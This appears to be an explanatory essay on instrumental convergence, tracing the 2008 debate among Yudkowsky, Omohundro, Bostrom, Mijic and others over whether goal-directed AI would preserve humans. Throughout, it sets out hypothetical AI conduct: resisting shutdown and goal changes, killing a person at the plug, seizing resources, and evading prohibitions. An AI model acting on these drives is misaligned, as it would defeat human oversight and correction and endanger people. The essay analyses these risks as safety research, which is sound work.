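# Universal instrumental values and whether a goal-directed AI would preserve humans

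## Goals, means and the paperclip maximizer

Universal instrumental values are things that an agent would want as means to almost any goal. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, whether a person or a program. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) used the phrase "universal instrumental values" around 2008. Most now speak of instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals lead capable agents to the same subgoals. Standard examples include getting energy and raw materials, which an agent can do little without, and continuing to exist. If the claim holds, people can predict part of what a powerful AI will do without knowing its goal. Some of those who debated the idea in 2008 also hoped that any capable agent would have reason to keep humans alive.

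### Means and ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays set off much of the debate, explained the distinction between goals and means in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with the example of a shopper who wants chocolate from a supermarket a mile away. Driving there requires getting into the car, which requires opening the door, which requires a key, so the shopper pockets the keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper no longer has a reason to drive there, so they take the keys out of their pocket and order a chocolate pizza by phone.

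Chocolate is the terminal value in this story because the shopper wants it for its own sake. (Strictly, the terminal value may be the pleasure of eating it, but the distinction doesn't matter here.) The drive, the open door and the keys have only instrumental value, because the shopper wants them only as a way to get chocolate and would stop wanting them if they didn't lead to it.

People rarely confuse goals with means when shopping, but they often do in abstract argument. Yudkowsky partly blames English, which uses "want" for both. "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" look alike, yet someone who came to believe that penicillin would kill her would fight just as hard to keep it away from her.

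### Utility and expected utility

Decision theory makes the distinction exact. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Actions do not get their numbers from this rule directly, because an agent seldom knows for certain what an action will bring about. Instead the agent takes each outcome that might follow, multiplies its utility by its probability given the action, and adds up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

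EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O

An ideal agent then takes the action with the highest sum. Yudkowsky uses the example of the sister, who has pneumonia. Suppose her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0, and her probability of surviving is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it.

EU(give penicillin) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

EU(withhold it) = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3

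The agent gives the penicillin. The formula is a standard for judging choices, but no real system could use it to make every decision, because even a moderately long plan has too many variants to list.

Only outcomes have utility in this scheme, and an outcome need not be a state of the agent's own mind. Yudkowsky's example is a mother who pushes her son out of the path of a truck and dies. If her utility function ranks futures by whether her son is alive, she chooses actions that lead to futures in which he is alive, whether or not she is there to enjoy them. Her choice therefore need not be a pursuit of her own satisfaction, as a philosopher might insist it was. Similarly, an agent that values some object in the world gains nothing by merely believing that the object exists.

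Penicillin has no utility of its own in the calculation. It matters only through the probabilities, and instrumental values in general depend on the agent's beliefs about what leads to what. When some state of affairs reliably leads to a desired one, however the agent brings it about, the agent can aim at that intermediate state first and avoid a great deal of calculation. The method of reaching the intermediate state can still matter, though. Getting into the car is a good step towards the supermarket, but not if the agent rips off the door with a steam shovel to do it.

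Confusing means with ends leads to two mistakes. The first is to think that an agent will neglect its means unless it values them for their own sake. Yudkowsky mentions people who suppose that a creature aiming only at spreading its genes would starve unless it also had a terminal value for eating. It would eat anyway, because starved creatures leave few descendants. The second mistake is to think that a means keeps its value after the facts that gave it value have changed. This matters for the fate of humans, because if an AI keeps them purely as a means, they are safe only until it has a better one.

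### The expected paperclip maximizer

Much of the argument about AI goals uses an imaginary agent called the expected paperclip maximizer. In *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. More exactly, its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The agent may have limited computing power and overlook options, as long as it prefers, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to produce the most paperclips.

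"Expected" has the same sense as in expected utility. Suppose one plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain, another yields 5,000 with probability 0.3 and otherwise none, and all the clips last equally long. The agent is risk-neutral, so it chooses the second plan, which has an expected yield of 1,500, even though that plan will probably produce nothing.

Yudkowsky has also used the word to discourage people from imagining a character inside the machine. In July 2010 a LessWrong user playing a paperclip maximizer named "Clippy" wrote of not wanting to become a "horrible robot that doesn't truly care about paperclips". Yudkowsky replied, in the comments on Kevin's post *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism* (2010), that a real paperclip maximizer would not talk like that. It would simply output the action that leads to the most expected paperclips, and he suggested thinking of it as "a ghostless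 device". Clippy asked whether humans were not ghostless devices too. That is a fair question about minds, but the definition does not depend on the answer, since it covers only what the agent chooses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related point that the word "psychopath" implies a departure from human norms, which never applied to such a machine.

An older version of LessWrong's entry *paperclip maximizer* explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, they stir no feelings. A reader who hears of an AI that cures cancer regardless of the harm starts to weigh the harm against the cure, which doesn't happen with paperclips. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky adds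 that paperclips stand for something worthless even on a very broad-minded view of what could have value.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, published the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He used it twice, first to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives, and then to describe an accident. In the accident, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system of a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field), which then converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

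It is uncertain who first thought of the paperclip maximizer. When Harris asked him, Yudkowsky said "As far as I know, it's me", and then, "It could still be Bostrom." In March 2003, Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians mailing list about an AI devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference some months later, but he may have written it before that post. LessWrong's entry once credited Bostrom, but later editors credited Yudkowsky instead.

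Bostrom and Yudkowsky also tell somewhat different stories. In Bostrom's, the programmers design the goal badly. In the version Yudkowsky recalls, they fail to control what goal the AI ends up with, and its utility function, as if picked at random, peaks at a tiny molecular shape like a paperclip. The difference matters a good deal for preventing the accident but much less for what happens to humans afterwards, because in both stories the machine places no terminal value on them.

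### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A paperclip maximizer is therefore possible, though many people find it hard to believe that a mind able to turn planets into factories would not notice that paperclips are pointless. Bostrom says "more or less" because a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal in memory, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis does not address how likely AI systems are to have particular goals, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to install.

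In his conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky argues that an agent could make paperclips for their own sake without any defect in its reasoning. He imagines a powerful visitor who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would work out how to make a great many. They would keep growing food and doing research, since both help with making paperclips, and they would not become any stupider. People can therefore apply their intelligence to the problem of what leads to the most paperclips as well as to any other, and an agent that makes paperclips for their own sake has to solve the same problem. Yudkowsky does not claim that every mind is like this. He thinks that humans would report different values if they became smarter, but that a paperclip maximizer would not.

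Keith Henson was an early doubter. In a reply on the SL4 mailing list, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004), he supposed that a paperclip machine might start to think about what paperclips are for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, which do a better job, and end up making magnetic media. That would make sense if the machine wanted paperclips in order to hold papers together. It would then be like the shopper who hears the news on the radio. But paperclips are the maximizer's terminal value, so no fact about storing documents makes them worth less to it.

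The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) give the most careful version of the doubt in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They take the standard argument for existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) to have two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but argue that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The first needs general intelligence, the broad human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. The second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

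Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved program for the board game Go. A program that thinks only about the board threatens nobody. To be dangerous, it must realise that it cannot win once someone switches it off, and perhaps that it would win more often if all humans were dead. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about such things would not also think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

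Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, answered Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He grants that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could reflect on its goal and consider whether another, such as preserving ecosystems, would be better. But he argues that it would judge both goals by its present one, and so would choose whichever led to more paperclips. That would nearly always mean keeping the goal it has. Häggström allows that it would change its goal if doing so served paperclip production or preservation, for example if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip in reach unless it changed, and promised to maintain a mountain of them if it did.

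He also concedes that his defence of the thesis fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever knows them must act on them. The maximizer would then give up paperclips. He admits that part of his reasoning here is circular, since it assumes that stable final goals like making paperclips are possible. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out.

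Häggström seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow question. Thinking more widely about means does not by itself supply a new standard for ends, and Müller and Cannon do not explain where the Go program would get one. If they are nevertheless right, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would soon stop being one, and human survival would depend on what morality requires. But Häggström cites Bostrom's worry that if morality demanded only the greatest possible pleasure, a perfectly moral machine might turn human bodies into something that feels more of it. Whether humans would be *useful* enough to keep is the pressing question only if the orthogonality thesis holds.

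### The debate of 2008

The thesis had no name yet in 2008, but the idea was familiar to readers of Overcoming Bias, a blog on rationality and the future written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. That year they also debated how an AI able to improve itself would change the world, in an exchange of posts such as *Hard Takeoff* and *Total Tech Wars*. Much of the discussion of universal instrumental values also took place in posts and comments. The arguments are often short, no referee checked them, and some of the most interesting claims are in brief comments on someone else's essay.

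Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit founded in 2000. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but by 2008 it had turned to the dangers, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Roko Mijic, a blogger and frequent commenter, proposed the means shared by most agents as a foundation for morality. Tim Tyler and Richard Hollerith, also regular commenters, discussed what very different agents would have in common. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist from outside the blog, wrote two papers in 2008 on what he called the basic AI drives. Many of the same people continued the argument on LessWrong, which opened in 2009.

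Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. One can know what goal its designers succeeded in giving it, know that it is a copy of a human mind and has inherited human motives, or, failing both, ask what it would need for almost any goal. Only the third is available for a machine whose goal nobody chose or understood, and the resulting forecast for humans looks bad at first. A paperclip maximizer needs matter, and, in the words of Yudkowsky's entry, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

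But an agent might need more than matter, and humans also know things, invent things, and can help or hinder it. The paperclip maximizer places no terminal value on humans, so it would keep them only if doing so led to more expected paperclips than any other use of the same atoms, energy and space. If we can predict the subgoals that capable agents share, is keeping humans alive one of them?

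## How different goals lead to the same subgoals

To show that a paperclip maximizer would keep humans alive, someone would have to derive that subgoal from the goal of making paperclips. Writers on AI have made similar derivations for several other subgoals, and Steve Omohundro's are the most influential. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, usually cited by its 2008 print date) argues that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm, because certain tendencies will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives.

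### Omohundro's chess robot

The usual example is a chess-playing robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives it a utility function that rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. How the robot works inside does not matter. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he counts as intelligent any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to succeed, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The robot does need some ability to predict the effects of its actions, including actions that change the robot itself.

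With that ability, it has a reason to improve itself. Suppose it plays 100 games a week and wins 60. If it spends a week improving its search algorithm instead of playing, it gives up 60 wins. If it then wins 61 games a week, it makes up the loss after 60 weeks and comes out ahead from then on. This reasoning requires only that improvements are possible and that the robot expects to keep playing long enough to make up the lost wins. But a botched change is permanent too. If it subtly altered the robot's goals, the robot would behave badly, by its present standard, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro concludes that such a system will study its own workings closely before changing them, and will write down its goals explicitly so that its later versions keep pursuing them.

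He doubts that designers could block self-improvement. A barrier around the robot's code becomes one more problem for the robot to solve. If they give it a kind of revulsion at changing its own code, it may build a second system to do the forbidden computation.

The drive towards rationality needs a stronger assumption. Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem, which grew out of John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. He takes it to show that an agent must act as if it maximized expected utility or be open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in Chicago, it will pay to travel to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. It prefers each destination to the city it is leaving, but it ends up where it started, having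 paid three fares.

Rivals in a market or in nature tend to punish only the flaws they are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI could look for every weakness it might have and repair those that are worth the resources. The argument therefore applies even without a population of competing AIs, as long as the flaws are likely to leave the agent worse off.

Goal preservation is a common subgoal because an agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. Omohundro argues that if someone tried to make the chess robot value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Suppose it would play 50 games of each in a week instead of 100 games of chess. The altered robot would be content with this, but the robot deciding whether to allow the change values only chess, so it would count the change as a loss of half its games. Häggström's defence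 of the paperclip maximizer against Müller and Cannon depended on the same reasoning.

The talk lists three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. The agent might delete a part of the function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. Or it might change its goals to influence others, a case Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. An agent that comes to value retribution for its own sake, and can show others that it does, may deter attacks it would otherwise suffer. In the later essay, Omohundro adds agents under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer partly altered goals to destruction. In every case except the self-referring one, the agent gives up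 some of its goal to save more of it.

An agent can also go wrong by tampering with its own score. If the chess robot's utility is the number in an internal register that records its wins, the easiest plan is to raise that number instead of playing chess. Omohundro compares this to rats that refused food and sex to press a lever wired to their pleasure centres. This problem does not arise if the utility function measures actual games won, because changing the register wins no games. The expected paperclip maximizer also avoids it, because its utility by definition depends on actual paperclips.

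Self-protection is the simplest subgoal to derive. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play while it is off. If the robot believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, Omohundro writes, it acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, and its utility function assigns no penalty to murder. For the same reason, the robot would want tougher hardware, backup copies and data stored in many places. The argument assumes that the goal lies in the future and that the robot's survival makes achieving it more likely. Copies weaken the second assumption, but Omohundro expects each copy to keep protecting itself because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

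Finally, the robot will want resources. Physical action and computation both use space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and an agent with more of these can usually achieve more of its goals. The chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It benefits from acquiring resources early because it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. If someone else already has them, the options are "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", and the robot's utility function ranks these only by how much chess they lead to.

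An efficient agent also has to divide its resources so that the last unit given to each part of the system adds the same expected utility, which Omohundro calls the "resource balance principle". If one more unit of energy adds three expected wins when spent on search and one when spent on sensors, the robot should move energy from sensors to search until the gains are equal.

### Bostrom's list

In the 2012 paper where he named the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom also took up this idea and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological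 perfection and resource acquisition.

Most of these are Omohundro's drives under other names, and Bostrom says the underlying idea is the same. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent might resist through willpower. He notes that most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

He also treats survival as secondary to keeping the goal. Humans tend to think of survival as more basic because it is usually one of their final goals. A program that can switch bodies or make exact duplicates of itself may place little value on any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. A paperclip maximizer would thus have no reason to avoid destruction if its successor made more paperclips.

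Bostrom differs most from Omohundro on rationality. Omohundro expected systems to remove their irrationalities because someone might exploit these flaws. Bostrom replies that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet clever bookmakers or has a policy of not betting, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Intelligence and knowledge also take resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Similarly, an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Cognitive enhancement becomes extremely valuable in one special case, when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it likes.

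The same qualification applies to technology, because developing it and learning to use it take resources. But Bostrom thinks the case for space travel is very strong for a superintelligence without rivals. A single self-reproducing probe could start a process that gathers resources across a large part of the observable universe, so the effort required is small even compared with a modest benefit from those resources. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for the planet, or computers to work out how best to use the planet's resources.

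He is more cautious about agents that have rivals or suspect they do. If others have already claimed everything within reach, a latecomer may have nothing to colonize, and he says we do not yet understand how such strategic considerations would change the list. He also warns that even a correct list would not let us predict what an agent will do, since a superintelligence may find ways of gathering resources that no human has thought of. His thesis is weaker than Omohundro's claim about "almost all systems", which I think makes it easier to defend.

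### An older idea with several names

The idea is older than Omohundro's papers. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a plan for designing a benevolent AI, mentions a scenario in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The AI acquires matter only because more matter means more computation, which helps with the proof.

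The same work calls some subgoals "convergent", but warns that convergence "doesn't lend the subgoal magical powers in any specific goal system". In 2008 a reader quoted this sentence back to Yudkowsky and said it had about settled the matter. The sentence means that an agent pursues a subgoal because it helps with that agent's own goal, and that its usefulness to other agents gives no further reason to pursue it. If keeping humans were useful for most goals but useless for making paperclips, a paperclip maximizer would not keep them.

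By 2008 the idea had several names. Omohundro had listed four "natural drives", among them efficiency and self-preservation, in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). Roko Mijic wrote of universal instrumental values, and Richard Hollerith of "goal system zero", which directs an agent to increase the security of whatever process carries out its goals and to improve that process's model of reality. Hollerith expected that increasing security would involve machines leaving Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. Tim Tyler suggested that these terms were all synonyms for one another and for "God's utility function", another phrase in use at the time. He later explained that they shared the idea that agents serious about their long-term goals will first take control of a great deal of space and resources, if only to avoid fates such as being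 eaten by aliens.

Tyler seems right that these writers predicted much the same behaviour, but they used the prediction differently. Omohundro offered it as a warning, Hollerith proposed a goal system, and Mijic wanted to turn the shared means into moral ends. Tyler set Mijic's step aside when he called the ideas the same, and one can accept the prediction without taking that step.

### What counts as convergent

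None of these writers said exactly how many goals must lead to a subgoal before it counts as shared. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site with many pages about AI safety, gives a more careful definition. It starts with a traveller who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller cannot tell what it is for, but can guess that intelligent beings built it, because many different projects would need an efficient way to move energy.

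Each goal Yₖ in a set of possible goals has a best policy πₖ, the one that an agent with that goal would expect to achieve it most fully. A class of strategies X, such as all those that involve gathering more resources, is convergent if it contains πₖ for most of the goals in the set. The policies need not be identical. A paperclip maker and a diamond maker will use their energy differently, but the best policy of each probably includes getting more of it.

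"Most" has no meaning until we say how much each goal counts, since there are endlessly many possible goals. Arbital suggests taking the computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, keeping those that can serve as workable utility functions, and requiring that the best policy lie in X for at least 90 per cent of them. The article admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and applying it still means judging by intuition whether a class of strategies would pass. (Later theorems on power-seeking replace the intuition with proofs, for simple models.)

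The need for a weighting also explains why "universal" is too strong. Yudkowsky argued this against Mijic in 2008, using the example of a green button. Whatever the button does, some possible mind has a utility function that favors not pressing it, so there is no button that every possible mind would press. He allowed that under some weighting of minds one could probably find buttons that a large majority would press, such as one that gives the presser free energy.

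For example, an agent with 10 units of energy could use 2 to build a collector that later returns 8, leaving it with 16. If it wants paperclips and each takes one unit, the collector lets it make 16 instead of 10. If it wants digits of pi and can compute a thousand per unit, it gets 16,000 instead of 10,000. But if it only wants to be switched off, the extra energy doesn't help. If the three goals have equal weight, building the collector is best for two thirds of the total weight, which is a majority but less than 90 per cent. If the third goal had only 5 per cent of the weight, that share would rise to 95 per cent.

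The result also depends on timing. If the collector takes a year to return the energy used to build it, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by next week should not build it. Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources without limit after it had made them. It could use the resources to check that there really were 32, and then to check again. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no drawback and no other action had a higher expected utility.

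Giving an agent a small goal is therefore not enough to stop it from gathering resources. Arbital describes an agent that probably would stop gathering them, because its goal takes only a bounded effort and its utility function also penalizes large effects on the world. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions goals that directly oppose the usual subgoals, such as using as few resources as possible or being as unintelligent as possible. Such agents are possible, but a designer would have to aim for them.

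People often claim convergence too easily because they compare a strategy only with doing nothing. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who wants to go to San Francisco and can buy a plane ticket from one person for $20,000 or from another for $400. Buying the $20,000 ticket is better than staying at home, but that is no reason to choose it over the $400 one. To show that a class of strategies is convergent, one has to argue that no strategy outside it would serve most goals better. This is fairly easy for a class as broad as "get more resources", because the alternative is never to get any more. It is much harder for something as specific as mining with pickaxes. Keeping humans alive is also a specific strategy, so one would have to argue that it serves most goals better than any other use of the resources humans consume.

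An agent follows a convergent strategy only as a means to its final goal. A paperclip maximizer would not tear down a working paperclip factory for its steel, at least until the factory had finished making paperclips. Wanting resources for their own sake could even reduce the number of paperclips it made, since it might hoard steel that it could have turned into paperclips.

### The same subgoal for rival agents

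Suppose the paperclip maker and the pi calculator are on the same plot of land, which has room for only one collector. Each has the subgoal of building it. The paperclip maker wants to end up with 16 units itself, and does not care whether the pi calculator has 10 or none unless this affects paperclips. The two agents get in each other's way because they have the same *type* of subgoal.

Mijic ran into this problem on his blog in 2008. He had written that, if the world is as Omohundro describes, a huge range of agents would come to share one view of how they ought to act. A commenter named Carl disagreed and asked him to consider agent X, which wants as much suffering and as little pleasure as possible, and agent Y, which wants the reverse. Each would like agents that share its values to acquire the abilities on Omohundro's list, but neither wants the other to become more capable. Each might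 even prefer a world in which agents had less capability in total, if its own side did better there.

Mijic answered that his wording had been ambiguous. He had meant that the right thing to do would be the same for each agent "considered in isolation", which is a much weaker claim. Two people who each want the last seat on a train have the same aim in isolation, but sharing that aim doesn't resolve their conflict. Carl's objection applies to humans as well, because they too need energy and matter for their own purposes. A paperclip maximizer that shares this need is more likely to compete with humans, unless it has some further reason to leave them a share.

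The conflict comes from different terminal values. If both agents on the plot wanted the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, and made them equally well, neither would care which of them had the collector. A conflict of interest also need not lead to war. One commenter in 2008 proposed that "destroy all other agents" was a universal instrumental value, at least where the others might have different goals. Tyler replied that animals rarely wage war on the rest of their species because they usually have more productive ways to spend their time, and that destroying everyone looks attractive only if one ignores the resources it would take. I think he is right about animals, which are fairly evenly matched with others of their species. His reply is less reassuring if one agent is so much stronger than the rest that destroying them would take few resources.

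### Do real agents behave like this?

Some critics doubt the whole derivation because known agents do not seem to fit it. One told Tyler on LessWrong that his list of universal instrumental values sounded plausible, but that humans and other real agents tend not to have them, even as instrumental values. *AI prediction case study 5*, an essay that examines Omohundro's thesis as a forecast, develops the objection. If AIs could have any motivation that a human can have, Omohundro's thesis implies that humans ought to show the drives too. But humans do not maximize expected utility, though financial traders may come closest, and only at work. Humans also rarely try to become more rational, and some actively avoid it. The essay concludes that the thesis needs more assumptions than Omohundro states.

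Tyler answered that humans are approximately rational economic agents and are generally worse off where they fall short. He expected advanced AIs to come closer to the ideal, because otherwise they would use up their resources without achieving their goals. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If we explain away every agent that lacks the drives as not yet advanced enough, no observation of present agents could count against the thesis.

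The human evidence also bears more heavily on some drives than on others. People do mostly avoid death and gather more than they need. But they lack the urge to perfect their own reasoning, a drive for which Bostrom had already weakened the claim, and they don't have a single goal that everything else serves. On this last point, another LessWrong commenter argued that there are things people won't do even for goals they sincerely profess, and that no human would say they care only about maximizing some function. If so, humans are evidence that an intelligent agent need not be a maximizer, but they are not counterexamples to a claim about maximizers.

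A different objection concerns the options that an agent can consider. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that Omohundro begs the question. A chess algorithm that searches only among chess moves will never find the option of disabling the person at the plug. If its search extends beyond the game, of course it may find such strategies. The essay adds that someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

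This objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, and Tyler conceded much of it when he noted that they have very limited sensors and actuators. But Omohundro was discussing systems that can predict the effects of their actions in the world. His argument depends heavily on that condition, which a maximizer with the power to turn planets into factories easily meets.

An agent might also change its goals. In 2008 a commenter argued that a sentient AI might "see through" its goals, as people in the Buddhist tradition can through meditation, and replace a goal like making paperclips with modesty or respect for other beings. He accepted Omohundro's conclusions only for some non-sentient systems. Tyler agreed that humans change their goals, as in religious conversions, but he expected more advanced agents to do so less, because a change of goal is normally a serious loss when judged by the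 agent's current goals. He added that we would consider an AI broken if it forgot what it was for, and asked why anyone would want to build such an AI.

The first of these arguments works for an agent that compares futures by an explicit utility function, as the paperclip maximizer does. It has little bearing on an agent whose goals are vague or prone to drift. The second concerns what designers want, which they do not always get. In Bostrom's story of the paperclip factories, the designers got something entirely different from what they wanted.

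Tyler never claimed that every utility function leads to the drives. He said a designer could include a clause that makes the AI turn itself off in 2100, which would keep it from expanding forever. He thought other drives would be harder to remove, and challenged his critic to find a utility function that lets humans turn an AI off without making the AI want to turn itself off. If the AI expects more utility from staying on, it has a reason to resist. If it expects more from being off, it has a reason to turn itself off or provoke someone into doing it. It is indifferent only if the two are exactly equal, and a small change in its circumstances could make them unequal.

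Designers might instead add a prohibition outside the utility function. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, argued in a later discussion with Tyler that a superhuman AI would look for ways around such a rule because it would obstruct the AI's goal. Tyler proposed putting the restriction inside the goal system. Muehlhauser answered that this would be as hard as the whole problem of making an AI friendly. A clause protecting humans would face the same difficulty. If it worked, humans would survive because designers had written their protection into the goal, not because an agent without that clause would find them useful.

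## The proposal to make shared means into moral ends

Omohundro and Bostrom derived the shared subgoals to forecast what capable agents would do. Roko Mijic drew a moral conclusion from much the same reasoning. In 2008 he proposed that people should adopt as terminal values whatever a very large set of agents would pursue as means. Most agents need energy, for instance, so having energy would become good in itself. If he was right, a superintelligence that only gathered resources and improved itself would be acting well. Its lack of interest in humans would not count against it unless preserving humans were also one of the shared means.

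### A list that doesn't depend on being human

Mijic published the proposal on his blog, Transhuman Goodness. *Links on consequentialism and transhumanism*, a post on another blog, recommends Mijic's blog and quotes his description of its subject as "rationality, the future of technology and the eventual fate of the human race". The blog later vanished from its old address, though a LessWrong reader reported that the Internet Archive still had it. The most accessible evidence of what he proposed is Yudkowsky's account and Mijic's comments in reply. Yudkowsky was attacking the idea, so his summary is not neutral, but Mijic's comments dispute his reasoning without objecting to his description of the proposal.

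Mijic's proposal was meant to find values that did not depend on who was listing them. Mijic quoted the American philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, which includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, truth, knowledge and wisdom. Most people would accept much of the list, but it looks like something a human would write, and a mind with a different history might write another.

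Mijic's method amounts to taking many agents with different terminal values, working out what each would do as a means to its ends, and keeping the means that nearly all of them share. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and it contains no moral claim. Mijic then added the moral claim that we ought to want these shared means for their own sake.

Mijic said that he wanted to formalize the philosophy of transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits. He thought this might become important if technology transformed the world slowly and without AI. A later reader guessed that he was instead trying to protect the role of effort in a good life, since something would be missing if people could achieve all their goals instantly. The reader thought that turning means into ends expressed this poorly, and the two ideas do seem different. Someone who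 enjoys climbing mountains values the experience of climbing, and would not care how many other agents find it useful.

### Goal system zero

Richard Hollerith had been thinking along similar lines for longer. The first part of his goal system zero was to secure the process that carries out goals, which he expected to require fast-moving machines and the capacity for vast computations. The second part was to refine that process's model of reality. He called this "physical research" because he considered physics and cosmology the disciplines most essential to the best current model.

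Both parts would appear on almost any list of convergent subgoals, which helps explain why Tim Tyler treated the two proposals as one idea. But Mijic proposed a rule for finding terminal values, with a result that depends on what a large set of agents would do, while Hollerith named the goal directly. They also had different uses in mind. Tyler's references include an essay by Hollerith whose title is a question about what goal to give a superhuman AI, and goal system zero was a candidate answer. Mijic later explained that he did not want anyone to build his values into a machine.

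Under goal system zero, humans matter only as contributors. One former adherent wrote on LessWrong that, while loyal to it, they had valued even their own life only for its usefulness to the system. In another exchange, someone asked an adherent to imagine a perfect proof that nothing they did could permanently affect reality. The adherent first said that they would then have no preferences. They later withdrew this, but admitted that they had not thought seriously about what they would want in that case. Most people could answer more easily, because they would still prefer a pleasant afternoon to a painful one.

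Tyler, in *Handicapped Superintelligence*, gives a more practical argument for staying close to such goals. He reports that Hollerith called deviations from the most fundamental goal "moral contaminants", and he thinks an AI with them would be at a disadvantage against one without them. His main example is an AI wired to obey humans. Humans travel badly in space, so an AI that had to keep them around would tend to stay on its home planet, where a large meteorite might hit it. If it met an alien civilization with no similar burden, the aliens would probably win. Tyler compares this to a scene in *Superman II* in which the villain attacks Superman through his concern for humans.

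This is an argument from prudence. Anyone who cares about humans would have to give up what they value so that a rival could not take it from them. A LessWrong commenter objected to Tyler that there is little use in filling the future with things we do only as means if we almost never get the things we value intrinsically. Tyler agreed, but replied that natural selection had already given humans values fairly close to the universal instrumental ones, so the choice was between giving up a few valued things now and risking many more later. The right choice then depends on the size of the risk, which he called a tricky issue, and he accepts that meeting another civilization any time soon looks improbable. Even a large risk would show only that some values are safer to have than others, not that they are better.

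### Driving with no destination

On 22 August 2008 Yudkowsky criticized Mijic's proposal in an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. He objected to the list of values and how Mijic arrived at it, and also to the reason for adopting it.

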